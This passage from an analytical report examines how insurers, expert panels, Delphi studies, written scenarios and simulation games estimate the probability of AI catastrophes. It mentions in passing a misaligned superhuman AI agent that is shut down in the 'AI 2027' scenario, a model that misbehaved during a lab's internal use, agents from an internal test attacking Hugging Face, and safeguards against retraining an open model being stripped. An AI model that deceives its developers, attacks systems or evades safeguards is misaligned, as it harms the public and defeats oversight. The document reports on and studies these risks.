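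Some insurers have moved quickly to limit their exposure. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI that any American insurer using its forms could adopt from January 2026. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39 of the 55 threats. None of the products in the study publicly offered cover for the losses that a single model's failure could cause across many insured firms.

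An exclusion is weak evidence about how likely a loss is. An insurer might exclude a risk because it expects large claims, because it can't estimate them, or because it wants to sell the cover separately at a higher price. Coverage is also weak evidence of likelihood. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, Leung and colleagues found that seven products covered *model drift*, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, although no incident in the data involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

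The policies on sale are small compared with the losses that could accumulate. One insurer in the study, AIUC, offers up to $50 million of cover. If one model's failure led 1,000 clients with policies of that size to claim in full, the claims would total $50 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above it. For comparison, they estimate American losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world, at some tens of billions of dollars.

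They also warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks froze construction and grounded aircraft. Harm could plausibly compound this way, but the claim also suits the report's argument for a larger insurance market. Its lead author works for AIUC, which benefits if businesses fear AI losses and believe that insurance can handle them. The co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, though not all of them endorse every claim.

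Leung and colleagues, who declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied, reach a similar view of accumulation. However, they draw on remarks by Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who also co-wrote the other report, so the agreement is not fully independent. They reason that if one failure can trigger claims from every client, adding clients no longer makes an insurer's losses more predictable, and this argument is easier to check than their sources' motives.

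Investors might take on some of this risk through *catastrophe bonds*, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The bond's price would give forecasters a rough market estimate of the risk, though investors also demand extra payment for uncertainty. According to Leung and colleagues, no such bond exists for AI accumulation, partly because there is no agreed trigger. Downtime may be a poor measure of losses, since a model could be offline for a day and cost insurers little, or keep running and produce bad advice for thousands of companies.

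Exclusions will also affect later forecasts. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at AI providers until they can manage the accumulation. That may protect the insurers, but their claims records would then omit those losses. A forecaster who used the records to estimate *λ* and *m* would measure only the losses that insurers had been willing to cover.

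## What expert panels predict, and how the question shapes the answer

An underwriter's probability for an imagined disaster is one expert's opinion. Other forecasters collect opinions from panels of hundreds of people, and these panels have produced some of the few explicit probabilities of AI harm over years and decades. The figures depend heavily on who answers and on exactly what they estimate.

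### Forecasting panels and Delphi studies

A *forecasting panel* answers questions about outcomes that anyone can check on a stated date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and *superforecasters* also answer the surveys. Most of the superforecasters once finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

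The institute usually reports the median, or middle answer, which doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of this variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous. Delphi studies often ask questions whose answers nobody can check later. This lets them cover vague harms, such as damage to democratic norms, but means nobody can score those answers for accuracy.

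Suitable experts are hard to find for either design. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both AI development and a field of risk, such as virology. Such people are even scarcer than experts in the field alone.

### LEAP's forecasts of harm

In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

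One airliner crash could meet the threshold for deaths. The financial threshold is much higher, since even the estimated American losses from the CrowdStrike outage would not meet it. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast of a serious accident or attack, and is compatible with a low chance of a global disaster.

The panel considered a global disaster in which an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

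| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that victims will report to the FBI. With slow progress, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 reach $93 billion or more. If losses grow smoothly between those dates, the total for 2026 to 2031 would be about $216 billion with slow progress and $309 billion with rapid progress. Even the median forecast for rapid progress implies growth of 22% a year from the 2025 figure,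 less than the 27% used in the simple extrapolation of the FBI's records.

LEAP can also cover slower harms when someone publishes a suitable measure. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that the number will be four or more by 2040. This outcome can be checked, but the forecast covers democratic decline from any cause, including causes unrelated to AI.

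Making a question checkable can also narrow it so much that it excludes closely related events. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

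### The yearly rate behind the answers

The panel's 62% forecast for the 50-death or $100 billion event between mid-2026 and the end of 2050 is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 4% a year, though the panel did not forecast a yearly rate itself.

Experts also gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

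| Period | Chance of the event by the end of the period | Average rate during the period |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 16% | 3.1% a year |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 5.1% a year |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 4.0% a year |

The rate varies a little but shows no lasting rise. This is odd, because LEAP's experts expect AI to become more capable and more widely used. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expects AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. If the chance of disaster grew in proportion to use, the rate would more than quadruple. For it to stay the same, the danger per hour of use would have to fall by more than three-quarters.

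Experts may expect safeguards to improve about that fast. They may also be unsure how dangerous AI is, which would make the average rate fall with each year that passes without a disaster. Or they may have chosen round numbers without thinking about yearly rates. The last explanation seems quite likely, since 25% and 50% are natural answers to questions about timing.

### Medians that do not belong together

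The 16% figure is also weak because it is the median answer to one question multiplied by the median answer to another, as though one person had given both.

Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 62%, 30% and 90%. If it happens by 2050, they put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 10%, 25% and 60% respectively. Multiplying the two medians, 62% and 25%, gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Multiplying each expert's own two answers gives about 6%, 8% and 54%, and the median of those is 8%, about half as high.

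The institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of the total risk of global catastrophe. It worked out the share for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Doing the same with the dates would show how far off the 16% is.

### Putting the scenarios together

Forecasters can combine the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one figure only if they know how likely each scenario is. In its first survey, LEAP gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the risks in the other two, then with these weights the overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 is between 1.9% and 3.9%.

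But as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events in 2030, so the 23% was not a probability of rapid progress. Someone could believe that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. That person should answer 36%, because 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

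At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its report but defended the format, arguing that the panel's future vote will give a definite answer to score forecasts against. It also said the mistake did not affect its main findings. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but the scenarios still lack reliable weights.

The slow scenario still includes AI progress, so it can't serve as a baseline for a world without it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even this scenario describes something close to human-level AI by 2030. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results have outpaced most panellists'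 short-term forecasts, which makes the criticism look weaker for software than it did. Still, subtracting the slow forecast from the rapid one shows only how much the speed of progress changes the risk, which could be much less than the total risk from AI.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but each rated only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each kind.

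For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no extra measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

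Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the four highest published averages for the most severe risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races to deploy AI | 16.6% | 7% |

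With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: three from the table, plus environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more.

It is hard to say what kind of effort would bring these reductions, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular number. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Estimates for the largest risks also fell the most, but perhaps only because they started higher.

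The way experts gave their answers may have raised the figures. Someone who knew nothing about a risk and spread the points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe, which is close to the highest averages in the study. A few very worried experts can also raise the average. If eight experts say 1% and two say 50%, the average is 10.8%, while the median is 1%.

Even within this panel, the ranking changed with the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most.

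### From separate risks to a total

The combined chance of catastrophe from the 18 risks depends on how much they overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Using the actual averages, complete overlap would give 21.5%, because the total can't be lower than the largest single risk.

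Under pragmatic mitigations, 24 independent risks of at least 5% each would give at least a 71% chance that one or more occurs. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be about 12%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap by design. A biological weapon made with AI's help, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Peter Slattery, who worked on the study, told MIT Sloan that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Adding competition to the risks it creates would count some disasters twice. The 85% is therefore far higher than what these experts believe, though nobody can tell from their answers by how much.

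### Why the two panels give different answers

LEAP's answers imply about a 16% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from a single category of risk by 2030 at 21.5%, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. If both groups had meant the same kind of event, the larger could not be more likely than the smaller.

Much of the difference between the two panels' forecasts probably arises because LEAP's panellists had to imagine one event, whereas the Delphi scale allowed losses to build up over five years. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a Delphi panellist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the loss exceeds $1 million, the scale's threshold for "substantial" harm, even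 if society as a whole benefits. If two million such workers did, the loss would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe without anything that LEAP would count as an event.

Even the figure for weapons and cyberattacks could include gradual losses. Five years of cybercrime at the level reported to the FBI in 2025 would exceed $100 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of that. Reports of the study tended to omit this detail. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although many of the experts may have been thinking of financial losses or damage to democracy.

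The choice of experts also matters. The Delphi study asked specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, about the dangers they study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. LEAP's panel is a broader mix of scientists, economists and people from industry.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, shows how large this effect can be. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, estimated the risk of disasters from AI, pathogens and other causes. They wrote down their reasons and argued in teams, and the experts and superforecasters exchanged views late in the process. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The 3% is the AI experts' estimate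 alone, though Saeri and colleagues cite it as the forecasters' estimate.

The arguments changed few minds. One participant thought people had run out of energy by the time the two groups met, so the tournament may have been a weak test of persuasion. The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, so part of the disagreement was about whether it would arrive at all.

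For LEAP's smaller event, however, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, so expertise does not always lead to higher forecasts. The gap in the tournament may be specific to extinction, where there is no past record and forecasts depend mostly on the forecaster's starting assumptions.

Forecasters who volunteer online can be more pessimistic than either group in LEAP. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. This forecast was listed in October 2025 on the page for *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting sites to within a factor of ten, but this is a very weak test because a forecast of 10% would agree with anything from 1% to 100%.

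Nobody has yet put the same question to both the Delphi experts and LEAP, or used both formats with one group. Doing either could separate the effect of the people from that of the wording. Until then, it seems safest to compare answers only within a panel, for example between its slow and rapid scenarios, and not to treat the difference between panels as a measure of how uncertain the risk is.

### AI-enabled epidemics, with and without safeguards

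A narrower outcome allows more specific questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

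The researchers also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

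These are annual risks. If each stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline, 12% with the influenza capability, and 4% with both the capability and the safeguards.

Doing well on a test of virology problems is weaker evidence of danger than enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus, yet it produced the higher estimate. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that experts were responding to a general impression of more dangerous AI rather than working out what each capability would let an attacker do.

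By April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team on the virology test. If the conditional forecast still held, the baseline should have risen towards 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later survey in which 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median of 0.3%. This is not a clean test, because the later survey used a different sample and defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. But its respondents seem to have been less alarmed by the result than the earlier panel had expected to be when it was hypothetical.

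### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

The median expert thinks an AI catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Something else could make both rapid progress and catastrophe more likely, so slowing progress would not necessarily cut the risk by 80%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an international race to build AI, and that progress is rapid in 80% of cases with a race and 20% of cases without one. The chance of catastrophe is 6% with a race and 1% without, whatever the speed of progress. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid should put the chance of a race at 80%, and the risk of catastrophe at 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%. After slow progress, the same reasoning gives 2%. The conditional forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, even though slowing progress without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

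LEAP's cybercrime forecasts appear to contain some of this effect. Experts expected losses in 2026 to be $31 billion if AI progress is rapid by 2030 and $25 billion if it is slow. Progress in 2027 or later can't increase losses in 2026. Faster progress during the rest of 2026 might account for some of the $6 billion difference, but the remainder is presumably there because experts took rapid progress as evidence that AI was already more capable and widespread.

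Panellists did have a causal mechanism in mind, since optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The institute reasonably claims only that its scenarios help it "partially identify" the added risk. The safeguards question comes closer to measuring a causal effect because it holds AI's abilities fixed and adds particular measures. Even there, governments might adopt strict screening only after a frightening attack, in a world that was already more dangerous. A survey could reduce this problem by asking what would happen if a law imposed the measures tomorrow and nothing else changed.

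A randomised trial avoids the problem for the outcomes it measures, because chance alone decides who gets the AI. Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters before and after the laboratory trial in which novices did no better with language models than with the internet alone. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

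The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this both to the trial's results and to the forecasters seeing one another's predictions, as in a Delphi study. Some forecasters may therefore simply have moved towards the group.

The trial measured laboratory skill, so the forecasters still had to judge how that skill would affect the risk of an epidemic. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the outbreak risk only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

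## Written scenarios and simulation games

A written scenario describes a sequence of events, how each one affects the next, and what governments and companies do about them. An expert panel's probability for an epidemic or a cyberattack leaves out what happens beforehand and how people respond. The underwriters in Carpenter and colleagues' proposal would price such scenarios, but most written scenarios don't include probabilities.

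People's reactions to an AI incident can cause much of the harm. In *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, hackers take over thousands of American servers. The authorities shut the servers down, and the shutdown contains the breach but causes billions of dollars in damage. A survey question about losses from AI-assisted crime might not cover that damage, because the authorities caused it.

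The timing of events matters too. Suppose AI raises a country's cybercrime losses from $1 billion to $2 billion a month, and new defences bring them back to $1 billion. If the attacks and the defences both arrive in January, the year's losses are $12 billion. If the defences arrive in July instead, the losses are $18 billion. A forecaster who knew only that both would arrive that year could not tell which total to expect.

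### Five scenarios with two endings each

CFG's five core scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control it. In "Plateau", AI ends up doing useful but narrow jobs. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", a frightening incident pushes governments to cooperate. In "Arms race", the United States and China compete for supremacy. In "Take-off", AI speeds up its own development until it reaches superintelligence. Each scenario has two alternative endings.

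To choose the stories, CFG listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. It defined each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 calculations. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the drafts with 20 outside experts. The experts' comments changed some of the content. For example, "Arms race" originally led to war, and CFG added an ending in which rival blocs settle into a tense balance.

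CFG decided not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It left out the possibility that powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The scenarios therefore show what misuse might look like, but readers can't estimate how often powerful open models would lead to it by counting scenarios.

### From a breakthrough to ransomware

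"Decentralised mayhem", one of the two endings of "Plateau", shows how harms can accumulate. In 2027 the fictional company FrontierAI gambles on a training run five times larger than any previous public one, and gets an agent that works reliably for long periods. Rivals hire its researchers and learn its methods. Four months later another company, OmniAI, matches the breakthrough and lets anyone download its model. OmniAI adds safeguards to stop people from retraining the model for malicious purposes, but by December a research group removes them without making the model less capable.

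Uncensored copies spread, and hackers use them to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments with ransomware. Disinformation grows, trust in digital news falls, and many older people feel increasingly alienated. The costly shutdown of American servers happens in early 2028. By the middle of that year, companies with closed models are selling protection against the attacks, and small businesses have little choice but to pay.

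Some of these harms compound, as the attacks worsen relations between the major powers, which then often ignore attacks on their rivals. But the story puts almost no numbers on the harms. CFG defines large-scale misuse as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a shift of over 3% in election results. A reader can't tell whether "billions" of damage and a loss of trust of unstated size would reach that level.

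The table lists the assumptions that the harms depend on. CFG's definitions suggest some of the signs, and the others are illustrative.

| Assumption | Sign that it is coming true |
|---|---|
| A huge training run produces reliable agents | A new model completes much longer tasks than the last one |
| An open company quickly matches the best closed one | The gap between open and closed models shrinks to a few months |
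| The safeguards against retraining fail | Someone publishes an uncensored version that scores as well on ordinary tests |
| Small organisations ignore the warnings | Known software flaws remain unrepaired months after a warning |
| Governments fail to act together | Countries stop helping one another investigate attacks |

The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of "Plateau", in which AI's abilities reach a "hard ceiling" and agents can't manage long tasks. The branch begins when a company breaks through that ceiling. A government that saw slow progress and planned only for a quiet decade would be unprepared for this ending and would have little time to change course, since only about half a year passes between the breakthrough and the uncensored copies.

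### One storyline in detail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story in detail rather than covering many scenarios. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and projects that by mid-2027 the company's AI agents will be doing most of its research and will have made progress ten times faster. The agents then create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, while the United States and China are in an AI arms race.

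The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts the ending called "Slowdown", in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview, summarise the original scenario's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

*AI 2027* is a written scenario with two endings. The team wrote the story through to an ending, scrapped it and started again. After finishing the first ending, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. They call the attempt "an impossible task", even though they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

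A single detailed chain of events is easy to criticise, which is useful. A reader who doubts that AI could make research ten times faster can see which step to dispute and which later events depend on it. But the whole scenario depends heavily on that step, whereas CFG's set includes futures in which the speedup never happens.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the original scenario, has since changed some of its premises. In the 2026 version, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. In another of the group's scenarios, "AI 2040: Plan A", the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, so superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, this scenario describes what the team thinks *should* happen. Reading 2040 as the team's new forecast, or averaging it with the date in the original scenario, would therefore be a mistake.

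### Four rates of progress

The OECD's scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describe what AI might be able to do in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but they don't tell a story. They express part of this as the length of task that AI completes more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The table gives their figures for software engineering.

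| Progress | Assumption about task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubles about every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips over five decades |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

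The days in the table seem to be 24-hour days. Starting from two hours, doubling every seven months gives roughly eight doublings by mid-2030, or 512 hours. That is 21 full days or 64 eight-hour working days, so the "continues" row may mean about three months of a person's work rather than one.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but considered a much wider range plausible. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and its lowest figure is already out of date. METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the table shows.

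An OECD web page, *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, notes that the OECD's AI capability trajectories contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses a similar range, grouping five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Such ranges can keep planners from relying on one speed of progress. But the OECD's trajectories cover only capability, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much harm each would cause.

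The designs are less independent than they look. Hobbs, Docherty, Kokotajlo and Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland all commented on CFG's scenarios, and the OECD team thanks the *International AI Safety Report* writing team for its input. This overlap partly explains any similarities between the futures in these works.

### Joining stories to numbers

Climate researchers have a well-developed method for turning stories into estimates, and CFG names it as one of its models. The *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* are five storylines about how the world might develop this century. In one, countries cooperate on sustainable development, and in another they become rivals and neglect shared problems. Researchers assign each storyline figures for population, education and economic growth. Computer models use these figures to calculate energy use, land use and emissions, and climate models then estimate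 the resulting warming.

Researchers can run the same storyline with and without a climate policy and use the difference in warming to estimate the policy's effect. Because many teams use the same storylines, they can compare results without first debating population growth. The storylines do not have probabilities attached to them.

CFG instead wrote the stories first and then added figures to match them. The figures cover the computing power used in the largest training run and AI's score on a test of research skill. In "Plateau", computing power initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 in "Take-off". Readers can use these figures to compare the stories, but not to calculate the damage in "Decentralised mayhem".

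An AI counterpart would need at least five trajectories over time. The table shows what "Decentralised mayhem" provides for each and what a model would still need.

| Path | In the story | Figure still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents find obscure software flaws | How much more often attacks succeed |
| Use | Developers, start-ups and hobbyists adopt the open model | Number of agents at work each month, and the share that criminals run |
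| Access | Uncensored copies spread from December 2027 | Share of criminals who have one |
| Safeguards | Limits on retraining fail, and new defences arrive in mid-2028 | Share of attacks stopped each month |
| Recovery | Society settles into constant vigilance | Time that firms take to repair damage, and whether trust returns |

With these paths, a modeller could run the story twice, changing only one policy. In the opening example, defences could arrive in July or in January, and the earlier start is worth $6 billion.

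The storyline is meant to keep the paths consistent. Access can't jump in 2027 if no company has released a capable model by then, and a government that is fighting its neighbours probably won't share warnings with them. A modeller who drew each path separately could easily combine a worldwide crime wave with companies that spend nothing on defence for ten years.

Even with all five paths, the result would be less reliable than an estimate of warming, because physics links emissions to temperature, while experts would have to judge how criminals' access to AI affects the amount they steal. It would make sense to start with cybercrime, where losses are at least recorded, and leave the erosion of democracy for later.

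### What recurs in simulation games

In a simulation game, players make the choices that a scenario's author would otherwise invent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort without seeing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

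Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among other places. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Teams stole one another's models and research secrets in almost every game. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it themselves, and governments usually made policy too late. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the bloc that was losing the race often attacked to stop the other from deploying its AI. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly over computer chips. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

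No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. If these were 43 independent observations of real companies, one could be 95% confident that the chance of a delay was below about 7%.

The three people who facilitated the 43 games also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and they compared notes between games. They filled in the standard record for only 17 games, and much of the evidence therefore comes from their memory. States in the game can win by building up military or cyber power, which rewards racing. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to persuade players that it might be fast.

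The results also depend on who plays. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many already worried about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, but this is better evidence of how a mostly Western group imagines China than of what China would do.

Real companies don't always behave like the teams in the game. In 2026 OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a long-running model after it misbehaved. The stakes were lower than at the end of the game, where a delay could mean losing the race, but the case shows why the teams' record of no delays should not be used to forecast what companies will do. Another 43 games with the same rules and similar players would mostly add information about the game.

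Games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. Players who had managed everything else well often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their model. A single such game can show a government that its plan ignores theft. This use fits the original aims in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which include identifying critical decisions and gaps in research.

### Why added detail misleads

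Detail makes a story more useful for planning but less probable. The "Decentralised mayhem" scenario requires at least five events: the training run succeeds, an open company matches it and releases its model, someone removes the safeguards, small organisations fail to prepare, and criminals attack on a large scale. If each event has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Adding five more events with the same probability would lower it to about 11%.

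A date, like any other detail, makes a scenario less likely. If someone has an 80% chance of eventually removing the safeguards but only a 20% chance of doing so by December 2027, adding that deadline lowers the scenario's probability from 33% to 8%.

Readers may find a scenario more convincing when it includes more events, because each event seems to explain the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension of relations would happen. The second group gave the higher probability, although the combination can't be more likely than one of its parts.

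The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because one story about it is improbable. The 33% is the chance of a single route to widespread AI-assisted hacking. If there were two other routes, equally likely and independent, the chance of at least one of the three would be 70%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test at a company with closed models, and the attack didn't require an uncensored open model. A defender who prepared only for the events in "Decentralised mayhem" would have been looking for attacks from the wrong source.

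### Stories as tests for plans

Scenario writers often argue that a scenario can be useful without being probable. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents scenarios as a way to find a course of action that "can withstand a range of future conditions", and adds that they are not predictions.

This is a good reply when the same plan helps in many futures. In CFG's scenarios, criminals attack local governments in "Decentralised mayhem", American companies suspend their services in Europe in "Silicon blackmail", and China and the United States attack each other's networks in "Arms race". A hospital that could work for a week without its computers would be safer in all three. If the preparation is cheap, the hospital's managers don't need to know which future is most likely.

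The reply fails when a plan helps in one future and does damage in another. In "Decentralised mayhem", governments ban the release of large open models only after the harm has begun, so an earlier ban might have helped. In "Silicon blackmail", an American restriction on large open models makes Europe dependent on a few companies that can threaten to leave. Suppose an early ban would save $60 billion in the first future and cost $20 billion in the second. If no other futures mattered, the ban would be worthwhile only if the first were more than a third as likely as the second. A government can't make that choice without at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

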